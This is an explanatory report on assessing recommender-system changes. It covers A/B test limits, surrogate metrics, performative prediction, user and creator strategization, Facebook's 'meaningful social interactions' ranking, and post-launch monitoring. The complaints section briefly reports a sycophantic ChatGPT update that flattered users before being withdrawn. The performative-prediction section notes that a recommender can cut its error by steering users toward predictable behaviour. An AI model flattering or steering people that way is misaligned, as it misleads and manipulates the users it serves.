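where s is the share of creators that remains and a describes how rare outstanding matches are. For completed stories they estimated a = 9.2. To keep that loss under 5%, each group would need about 62% of creators, which is impossible with two separate groups.

In a real A/B test, both groups suffer the loss, so most of it cancels out of the comparison. But the company is measuring the new version on a worse app than its users will have. Losses across the whole feed were about a tenth as large as those for new creators, so the problem is worst for tests of how a platform treats new creators.

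### How long a test has to run

According to Sigerson and colleagues, tests typically last three days to three months. Companies care about results over a quarter or a year, and workshop participants agreed that most tests can't run that long. Staff therefore extrapolate from short-term results and weigh the estimate alongside costs and other considerations the metrics leave out.

An effect can change size over time. People may click on a new feature because it is new, and lose interest within days. The workshop participants thought such novelty effects were common but disagreed about how often these effects change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after its introduction, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%.

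Other effects grow over time. Participants said that a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily users. If the remaining gap halves every month, a test shows 1 − 0.5^t of the final effect after t months, which is 16% after a week, 29% after two weeks and 88% after three months. A two-week test could easily find no significant effect from a change that will eventually have a large one. On the music service Pandora, playing more or fewer advertisements could have more than twice as much effect after a year as after two months.

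Companies use short-term measurements, called surrogate metrics, to predict long-term outcomes. The simplest surrogate is the outcome itself measured over a shorter period, such as viewing in the first two weeks to predict viewing over two months. The workshop participants called this an autosurrogate and found it hard to improve on. It works less well for rare events such as booking a holiday, for radically new products, and when raising revenue now reduces engagement later.

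A surrogate index combines several short-term measurements into a prediction of a long-term outcome. It estimates a change's long-term effect correctly only if the change affects the outcome entirely through those measurements. A permanent change to a ranking doesn't strictly meet this condition, because it keeps affecting people after the test ends. The condition can also fail when staff try to raise the surrogate directly. Suppose people who return after seven days tend to stay for months. If the app sends everyone a notification on day seven, more people will return that day, but they may be no more likely to stay.

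A surrogate learned from ordinary usage data can also mislead. People with a lot of free time use an app heavily both this week and next year, but getting someone to use it more this week doesn't give them more free time next year. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, methods based on such data sometimes got even the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

Past experiments are a better source, though they can also mislead. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will score higher in both the short and the long run, even when the versions are identical. Across many weak experiments, these chance differences make the surrogate look more predictive than it is. Analysts can avoid the problem by splitting each experiment's users in two and comparing the short-run effect in one half with the long-run effect in the other. But many companies have too few long experiments. *Evaluating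 Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare rules for deciding what to launch, and adopted a new surrogate as a result.

### How often the long run reverses the short run

Most workshop participants didn't consider reversals of sign a common problem. They suspected that published work overstates them because they are interesting. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft team that found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. They also cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which decisions after two weeks matched decisions after two months 95% of the time.

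In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data to predict the average outcome over 63 days for 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They assumed that Netflix would launch any version with a significant gain. The 14-day predictions identified 65% of the versions that had a significant gain over 63 days, and 79% of the versions predicted to have one did.

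These percentages imply that about 96 of every 1,000 versions would pass at two months. The two-week rule would approve 62 of those, miss 34, and approve 17 others, so the two decisions would differ on 51 versions. Rejecting every version would match the two-month decision about 90% of the time, so 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. More reassuringly, the two-week rule never approved a version with a significant loss at two months.

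The reversals that do occur seem to happen mostly in a few kinds of test. The workshop participants named changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive monetization in games, and some pricing experiments.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known test in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality signals. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with advertisements had the largest effect. After a month, this group was more active than other users on most measures, and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active. The 0.4% figure comes from a leaked internal document, and the two-year result comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

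YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a group without the change. This account comes from Cristos Goodrow, then a senior engineer at YouTube, as quoted in a book. If YouTube had judged the change by watch time at three weeks, it would have dropped a change that later increased watch time.

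Sigerson and colleagues list other cases in which the early effect differed from the later one. When Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, time spent on the app fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often.

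Reversals can be rare overall and still be common in the tests that matter most to an assessor. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and 20 reverse, an overall rate of 2%. If 50 of the tests concern content quality and 15 of those reverse, the rate for quality changes is 30%. These numbers are invented because nobody has published a systematic count. The heavier comment weight looks like a risky case because it promotes videos that people respond to, whether or not they are glad to have seen them.

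Companies' long-running experiments are also a biased sample, because teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and keep long tests for their most important changes. The workshop report concludes that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, even if a platform can run only a few. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to withhold design changes from some users for 12 months or more.

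### From business metrics to harms

Almost all of this evidence about short and long tests concerns activity, retention or revenue, so it applies to harms only when they make people use the app less. Clickbait may do that, because people get tired of it. Starting to argue with strangers every evening is less likely to, because someone who does this may open the app more often than before.

A company looking for improvements can also tolerate mistakes that an assessor can't. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing 35% of the good versions is acceptable, because a company can run more tests if they're shorter, and 53% more tests would make up for the loss. But another successful test doesn't make up for a harm that nobody noticed. The Netflix percentages imply that about 11% of versions had a significant loss at two months, while the two-week tests predicted a significant loss for only about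 6%. So the short tests would have missed around half of the losses, even on the company's own metric.

Surveys can measure harms more directly, but the average effects are small. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A test needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, and about 157,000 for a shift of 0.01. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing between users with its new "meaningful social interaction" ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the groups were of equal size, the survey would probably have detected a shift of 0.02. It could still have missed a serious effect on 1% of users, and such rare harms mostly have to be found by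 monitoring after launch.

Narrower questions are more likely to show a change. An internal Instagram study found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, though general wellbeing didn't change. At Facebook, ranking political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test. To test the heavier comment weight, staff could ask people whether they had been insulted in the past week instead of how satisfied they are with their lives.

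Surrogates are less helpful here. To learn which short-term measurements predict a harm a year later, a company needs past experiments that measured that harm a year later, and few exist. Short tests also include too many very active users and miss anyone who has already left the app because of the abuse.

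## Anticipating how users and creators will change their behaviour

Even a long A/B test with good measures records only what people do while most of the audience still has the old version. Some reactions to a new recommender begin as soon as one person has it, but others begin only once adapting to it is worth the effort.

| Reaction | On the imaginary app | What a test on part of the audience can show |
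|---|---|---|
| Users respond in a way nobody intended | Viewers stay up late to follow quarrels | Most of it, if staff measure the right outcome for long enough |
| Users steer their feeds | A viewer comments on cooking lessons to get more of them | Some of it, but not what people do once they hear about the change |
| Creators make what the ranking rewards | A cook ends each lesson with a question that starts an argument | Very little, because most of the cook's viewers have the old version |
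| Hostile actors exploit the ranking | Someone buys thousands of fake comments | Very little, because fake comments don't pay yet |

### Predictions that change what they predict

All of these reactions change the data that the recommender's models learn from. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that affect the outcomes they are meant to predict, a framework introduced in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020). A survey with the same main title (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. If a platform predicts that people will like a video, it displays the video prominently, and more people watch it. But if a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

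Suppose an app predicts how many seconds people will watch a video, and gives videos with high predictions a better place. The true average is

average = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

Before deployment, no prediction affects anyone, so watch time depends only on the video itself and averages 10 seconds. A model trained on that data predicts 10 seconds, and an offline test on the same data would find no error. After deployment, the video's place in the feed adds 5 seconds, raising the average to 15.

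| Stage | Prediction in use | Average it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | none | 10 |
| Deployment | 10 | 15 |
| First retraining | 15 | 17.5 |
| Second retraining | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 |

Each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 20 seconds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a more general version of this watch-time example. If average watch time is a + b × prediction, the only prediction that comes true is a ÷ (1 − b), which here is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. Repeated retraining converges to this value from any starting point if b is between −1 and 1. If b is 1, each retraining raises the prediction by 10 seconds and no prediction comes true.

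The standard theorem covers more complicated models. It says that retraining settles down if

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best fit, and β is how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of that error. In the watch-time example, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

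*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that in some systems, no prediction stays correct once people respond to it. Suppose drivers crowd onto a road whenever an app predicts a delay of under ten minutes, causing a delay of twenty, and avoid the road completely otherwise. Any delay the app predicts will then be wrong. Economists proved in the 1950s that this can't happen if people's response changes gradually as the prediction changes and the outcome stays within fixed limits.

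Engineers can also make a model settle by penalizing large predictions. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty works however strong the positive feedback is. But the prediction it settles on can be inaccurate. If b is 1.2, for example, a moderate penalty can hold the prediction at 33 seconds while people watch for 50.

A model that settles without a penalty matches its own data but may still be bad. For example, a cooking lesson might hold people for 12 seconds on its own merits and gain little from a good place in the feed (b = 0.2). A quarrel might hold them for only 8 seconds but gain more from a good place (b = 0.6) because commenters return to argue. The first model predicts 12 and 8 seconds, so it puts the lesson first. After enough retraining, the predictions settle at 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 for the lesson and 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 for the quarrel. Both predictions are correct, but the quarrel is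 now first.

Staff who checked this model against new logs would find nothing wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare settled models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it. They also distinguish learning what people do from steering people towards behaviour that suits the model. A recommender can reduce its error by making its users more predictable, and staff can't tell from an accuracy score whether it has done this or learned better.

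A company can use two retrainings to estimate the feedback. In the example, the prediction rises by 5 and then by 2.5, so b is 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5, and staff can calculate the final value of 20 without waiting for it. This works only if nothing else changes between the two retrainings. A school holiday, for example, would distort the estimate.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

In 2022 a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users tried to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes how the platform tested the campaign.

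From 29 April to 6 May, 10% of users were in the treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a constant to the ranking scores of the reminder videos for these users. It stopped adding the constant once a user had received one reminder, so this directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets in a day. The researchers then compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group.

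About 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group received a reminder. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. If the whole difference came from the people who received a reminder only because of the campaign, their late-night use nearly doubled.

After the reminder campaign ended, overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

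The researchers call their explanation "forced exploration". They think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little evidence that they would like more. The campaign made it show them one such video, people responded, and later updates gave them more videos of related kinds. The share of games in the treatment group's feeds rose by 3.9%, anime by 2.2% and sport by 1.2%, while books fell by 2.4%.

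The researchers checked this explanation in several ways. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, so the ranking bonus had worked as designed. People also didn't watch more live streams, which the bonus didn't apply to, though they might have if the celebrities had simply made them like the app more. The changes lasted for weeks and affected most of the 38 content categories, whereas the effects of persuasion or novelty should have faded quickly and had little influence on unrelated kinds of video.

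Advertising was a more serious alternative explanation, since the clips might have made people want more celebrity content. To test this, the researchers measured separately what the recommender showed and what proportion of it people chose to watch. The recommendations shifted most towards categories that fans of celebrity videos already saw a lot of. People also watched a larger proportion of what they were shown, but this increase was not clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity content, as it should have been if the clips had acted as advertising for celebrities.

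These checks make the explanation plausible but don't prove it. The researchers inferred the recommender's updates from its output. Games gained more than celebrity entertainment itself, which rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards. Some of the shift may also have come from people watching at different hours. The researchers expected the largest response from users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

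The rise in use is much more certain, because the evidence for it comes from random assignment and doesn't depend on the explanation. A test on a tenth of the audience was enough to find it, since each person's reaction showed up in their own usage. Shared training data probably made the measured effect too small. But if staff had counted only how many people watched a reminder, they could have declared the campaign a success. The experiment didn't measure sleep or wellbeing, so it can't show how much harm the extra hours did.

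### Users who steer their feeds

People also change their behaviour on purpose to influence what they are recommended later, which researchers call *strategization*. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for it with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results.

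Every participant listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. The researchers told some participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing. Because the songs were random throughout, differences between the groups came from what people believed about the algorithm.

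People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, so they seem to have given up some listening in order to send more feedback. People told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered.

Participants who heard that likes are important may have pressed "like" more because they thought the researchers wanted them to. But this doesn't easily explain why people who expected recommendations also made more use of the pause button and other controls that the instructions never mentioned. Surprisingly, the researchers found no significant evidence that expecting recommendations made people respond more strongly to information about the algorithm.

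In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering their recommendations on real platforms. This number is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely over ten attempts. One participant had "liked" a Blink-182 song they hated in order to get more punk. Others avoided "liking" songs they enjoyed, in case the platform sent them too many similar ones.

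Some people try to steer other people's feeds too. In a survey of 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content for this reason. One ignored a post in the hope that the platform would show it to fewer people.

All this makes engagement harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues point out that a new recommender may get more likes in a test because its suggestions are worse and people are working harder to correct them. The algorithm can also misread these efforts, according to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025). Steering doesn't always work. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes an experiment in which the feeds of accounts on TikTok's mobile app responded both to deliberate signals and to passive ones such as viewing. But users may struggle to get rid of unwanted videos, partly because the most effective deliberate signal,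 "Not interested", is hard to find in the app.

An ordinary A/B test includes people's reactions to changes they notice in their feeds, but not the effect of public knowledge about those changes. In the music experiment, a few sentences about the algorithm changed behaviour substantially, although the algorithm stayed the same. If newspapers report that the imaginary app now counts comments double, people who like cooking lessons may start commenting on them, which might even improve their feeds. To measure the effect of knowing about the change, the company could tell a random part of the test group about the new weight and compare them with the rest of the group.

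### Creators and the ranking

For a creator, what matters is how the ranking treats a video across the whole audience. Suppose the cook on the imaginary app considers ending each lesson with an insulting question about people who put cream in carbonara. More viewers would comment, but fewer would finish the video or like it. With the app's formula, the scores might be:

| Video | P(finish) | P(like) | P(comment) | Score at comment weight 4 | Score at comment weight 8 |
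|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lesson | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Lesson with the question | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The question lowers the score by 0.02 at the old weight and raises it by 0.10 at the new weight. During a test on 1% of users, the cook would lose a little with 99% of the audience to gain with the other 1%. If views rise and fall in proportion to the score, the question increases the cook's total views only when more than 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or about 17%, of the audience has the new version. So the company could run a test on 2% of users without making any mistakes and still see no insulting questions.

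The same reasoning applies to fraud. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, note that rewards for early engagement help explain why people use click farms and bots. Suppose a fake comment costs one cent and, once everybody has the new ranking, brings 20 extra views worth a tenth of a cent each to the buyer. The buyer then gets two cents' worth of views per comment after launch, but only a fiftieth of a cent's worth during a test on 1% of users.

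Ordinary tests can detect one kind of creator reaction, because people who make videos also watch them. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report an eight-day experiment on a large video platform in January 2021. The platform hid a random 15% of its most popular creators from a tenth of its users. These users watched 1.34% less video than a control group but uploaded 2.71% more videos. The researchers suggest that seeing many popular creators makes people think the competition is too strong. The new uploads didn't get more engagement than before, so better rewards can't explain the increase.

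Evidence about how rewards change behaviour has to come from changes that affect a whole market. *AI orchestrator* studies a food-sharing platform that replaced location-based recommendations first with popularity-based ones and then with personalized ones. Sellers concentrated on a few offerings after the first change and introduced more new products after the second. These were natural experiments without random assignment, so other developments on the platform may have contributed to the sellers' responses.

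A ranking can also give creators too little reward for quality. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that if an algorithm only maximizes relevance for viewers, creators have no reason to make an effort and quality collapses. The platform may do better by also showing good videos to some people who care less about them, because the extra attention motivates creators to make better videos, which other viewers value. Real creators have other motives, such as pride in their work, so the collapse is a limiting case, not a forecast. But a test with a fixed stock of videos would miss any decline in quality, so the relevance-only algorithm would look ideal.

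### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 people were liking, commenting and resharing less on Facebook, and the company decided to rank its News Feed by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve wellbeing, but internal documents show that the fall in engagement was another reason. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later disclosed many of these documents to the American authorities.

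Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, give different values for event replies but the same values for everything else. Facebook could also multiply the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant, and was worth 30 points before this adjustment, if it had at least five tokens (roughly words). So a five-word insult from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, compared with 0.3 for a stranger's like.

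Staff built the first version in just over a month. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used earlier experiments to estimate how likes and comments affected people's later posting. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had also run three tests on a subset of users before the launch, with different strengths of the new measure. The company announced the change on 11 January 2018.

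The change did fairly well by its own measures. Tests in August 2018 suggested that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users thought their feeds had become worse.

Publishers and politicians told Facebook that they had adapted. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained by email that the most divisive posts did best. A post mocking white people had received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching an audience. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

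An internal report from April 2019 described similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents but used what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

Facebook's own analysts found some support for this. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and domains. Other researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In early tests, false civic and health information spread less when Facebook gave less weight to predicted reshares and comments further down the chain. Facebook made that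 change for civic and health information in 2020.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Its spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The spokeswoman who spoke to Metz said the new ranking wasn't a "sea change", because the old one had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

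The documents establish what the weights were, what staff warned about and what outsiders told the company, but they leave more doubt about cause. Peretti had a stake in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. A party that has turned to attacks may also prefer to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz report that insults and threats on public Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise without any change in ranking. The analysis of clicks shows only a correlation, and a divisive story can attract both clicks and angry comments however Facebook ranks it.

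The tests on reshares are stronger evidence that the ranking spread harmful posts, but they don't show how many publishers wrote such posts because of it. The main evidence for that is the publishers' and parties' own accounts. These came from several countries and describe the behaviour that the points rewarded, so it seems likely that the change made some publishers and parties more negative. It has not been proven that the change made politics more hostile overall.

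An experiment on part of Facebook's audience couldn't have settled this, because users with and without the new ranking could see posts from the same publishers and parties. If changes in those posts did harm, they could have harmed both groups, and a comparison between the groups could have missed most of it. During the three tests before launch, publishers also had little reason yet to change what they posted.

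### What a company can work out before launch

Staff can anticipate some reactions by asking how someone could raise a score with the least effort, as in the cook's case. This incentive analysis needs no data from the new system. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a Facebook employee asked whether giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Company data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. When Facebook finally cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users were just as active as before.

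*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, 2023) offers a more formal version of this analysis. It describes "exposure games", in which creators compete for the exposure that an algorithm gives out. An assessor can use such a model to look for the kinds of content that an algorithm would encourage, though the results depend on assumptions about what creators want and know. Incentive analysis also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. It can show that cooks will benefit from asking insulting questions, but not whether 1% or half of them will do so.

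Creators may have a better idea of how they would respond, so the company could ask a varied group of them, including small creators as well as stars, what they would do if comments counted for more. Creators who expect to lose views have a reason to exaggerate the dangers, and the company would have to allow for that. Describing several possible changes without saying which one is planned would make it harder for participants to prepare for the real one. After launch, staff can compare the answers with what those creators upload.

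To measure the size of the reaction, the company can launch the new weight for everyone in one region. Local creators then have nearly the same incentives as they would after a full launch, and staff can compare new videos from that region with new videos from similar regions that kept the old weight. Facebook has varied its ranking by country. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an announcement of a ranking experiment to reduce inflammatory content and misinformation in high-risk countries such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

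A regional test has to run long enough for creators to notice what works and change their habits, which may take months. If there are only a few regions, the estimate will be imprecise, and the result may not hold elsewhere. Facebook found in April 2018 that its new measure was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined the measure with more video.

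The choice of region matters too. If the imaginary company launched the heavier comment weight only in Portugal, and Portuguese creators got 90% of their views from Brazil, only 10% of their audience would have the new version. That is below the 17% at which asking the question becomes worthwhile for the cook, so the test would probably miss the reaction it was meant to detect. Hungary would be a better choice if most of Hungarian creators' viewers are in Hungary.

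## Monitoring after launch

Once the app gives comments more weight for all users, creators and fraudsters have a reason to exploit the change. Monitoring can detect the results because it measures how people use the app after the change. But a full launch leaves no control group unless the company keeps one, so staff may see a shift without knowing its cause.

| Instrument | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Can it show cause? |
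|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence sampling | More or less of a known kind of harmful content | Harms that no policy describes | No |
| Repeated surveys | Bad experiences that leave no trace in the logs | Rare harms, and people who have left | No |
| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure | Harms that people don't notice or don't report | No |
| Automated checks of recommendations | Single recommendations that make no sense | Harm from many sensible recommendations in a row | No |
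| Alarms for changed data | Sudden shifts | Slow shifts, and whether a shift is harmful | No |
| Holdout | Differences between the old and new versions | Effects that reach both groups | Yes |

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users that the company keeps on the old version after launch. The other instruments describe what is happening, and staff can also use them to compare the holdout with everyone else. If a survey finds only that 6% of users were insulted last week, staff can't tell whether the new comment weight contributed. But if the rate is 6% among users with the new weight and 5% in the holdout, and the samples are large enough, the new weight caused the difference.

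### Counting what people saw

Staff on the imaginary app could estimate the prevalence of hostile comments (their share of all comment views) by drawing a random sample of yesterday's views and having reviewers label each comment as hostile or not. Because they sample views, a comment that a million people read counts for much more than one that few people opened.

Rare content takes a lot of labels. For a prevalence p and a margin of error h, a simple random sample needs about

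1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ h²

labels. If 0.05% of views are of hostile comments and staff want to know this to within 0.01 percentage points, they need roughly 192,000. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

Pinterest has measured the prevalence of policy-violating content daily for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company keeps the cost down. A model scores content for risk, and the system samples high-scoring content more often. The estimate corrects for this by weighting, so a picture that is ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. In a simulation, this method made the confidence interval about 46% narrower for the same number of labels, a gain that would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels.

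A language model then labels the sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and people check some of its labels. On the imaginary app, this method would help with the detector that works only in English. A risk model that is poor at Portuguese makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because every comment still has some chance of being sampled. But the labeller still has to recognise insults in Portuguese.

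Labelling errors matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose the labeller catches 90% of hostile comments but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. With a true prevalence of 0.05%, the measured figure is

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1% × 99.95% = 0.145%

which is almost three times too high. If the true prevalence then doubled, the measured one would rise by only 31%. Staff can correct for this if they know both error rates:

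true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Pinterest estimates the error rates from a random part of each sample. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. The imaginary company's plan allows hostile comments to rise by no more than 5% in any language, so it would need at least this much precision for each language. A language with a tenth of the views would get about a tenth of the labels. If hostility were equally common there, the smallest detectable change would be around 16% to 21%. Dobi and colleagues also found that in many policy areas, daily swings came mostly from borderline cases and changes in the topics people were viewing,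 which more labels don't fix.

Prevalence also doesn't show how harmful views are spread among people, as with the sad videos that could reach everyone a little or 50 people constantly. Dobi and colleagues propose also measuring the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item, but leave this for future work. Even that wouldn't separate a person who saw one from a person who saw a hundred.

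### Surveys and complaints

Some harms leave no record that a reviewer could label. A company has to ask users whether they regret the time they spent on an app or have lost sleep because of it. Howard and colleagues describe several methods for doing this, including diaries and questions sent at random moments about what a person has just seen. They warn that such answers are often less accurate than recorded behaviour.

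Meta has used a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework to ask minors about hate speech, unwanted sexual advances and other harms. Moehring and colleagues note that the results became public only through lawsuits. They also suggest asking older users what happened to them on the platform when they were younger, which might reveal experiences that they recognised as harmful only later.

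Repeated surveys can mislead when unhappy people leave. Suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 users are regularly insulted, and 40 of them quit. In the next survey, the share of users who are insulted falls from 10% to about 6% (60 of 960), although nobody is being treated better. A company can reduce this problem by choosing a group of users at the start and surveying them even after they quit the app.

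Complaints are useful because people can report a problem that no survey asked about. But they are a poor guide to how common a problem is. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, and people who look for harmful content may not want to report it.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose using complaints more systematically. People affected by a system would report specific experiences with it, and an organisation would combine the reports over time and act when certain patterns appeared. The organisation could be the company itself, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator. The proposal concerns AI systems in general, and the researchers know of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

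Dai and colleagues take as their model VAERS, the American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a Covid-19 vaccine proves very little, since people also get heart inflammation for other reasons, so the people who run VAERS look for side effects that appear unusually often for a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed the heart inflammation in individual patients, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by group earlier could have confirmed this sooner.

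They give three possible examples of people reporting problems with AI systems. Loan applicants could report suspected discrimination to a nonprofit, which would look for groups that a bank's algorithm treats badly. Clinicians could report mistakes by software that writes up medical appointments, and a hospital might find that many of the mistakes involve medicines taken on a schedule. ChatGPT users could report dangerous flattery to OpenAI. Something similar happened informally in April 2025, when so many people complained online about a sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew it after about a week. That problem was easy to illustrate in a funny or alarming post, and a problem that was harder to share might not have attracted the same attention.

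In an example closer to recommender systems, Mozilla used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect reports about YouTube in 2020 and 2021. Mozilla found that recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

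Comparing the number of reports from different groups can be misleading if the groups report at different rates. Suppose abuse affects 10,000 English speakers and 20,000 Portuguese speakers on the imaginary app. If 2% of the English speakers report it and only 0.5% of the Portuguese speakers do, the company gets 200 reports in English and 100 in Portuguese. It could wrongly conclude that abuse mainly affects English speakers. Dai and colleagues also mention organised campaigns of false reports, and companies that collect reports but have little incentive to act on them.

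Staff need a random sample to learn how common a reported problem is, just as they do for problems found through a bounty. For example, if people complain about insults under cooking lessons, staff can label a random sample of the comments there.

### Automated checks and alarms

A language model can also check a live system's recommendations before enough complaints or clicks accumulate to reveal a fault. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe such a program at the American retailer Target. Every four hours, it works as follows:

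1. It samples products, favouring popular ones but including some that few people view.
2. It retrieves the items that the live system recommends alongside them.
3. A language model scores how well each recommendation fits, from 1 to 10.
4. Low scores trigger an alert, and the model suggests a cause, such as a wrong category or bad data.
5. People review the alerts and investigate.

MOSS has run for more than six months and uncovered two confirmed faults. One was a calculation error that spoiled recommendations for rarely viewed products in a few categories. These products had so little traffic that overall click rates could easily have hidden the problem. The other fault was in the items the site used to fill up its lists, which led it to recommend a horror paperback for adults next to a board book for small children.

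Staff tested a replacement for the faulty lists offline, using 99 products. The alert rate, meaning the share of recommendations that scored 3 or less, fell from 41.6% to 9.8%. The replacement also returned fewer recommendations, 348 compared with the old system's 995. The researchers haven't yet measured the effect on customers in a live experiment.

The language model makes many mistakes. On 419 recommendations that people had labelled, the version in use missed about 42% of the bad ones, and about 47% of its alerts were for acceptable ones. An earlier set of instructions had been more accurate overall, but Target chose the current one partly because it produced a manageable number of alerts for reviewers. The model was OpenAI's o3, and newer models may do better.

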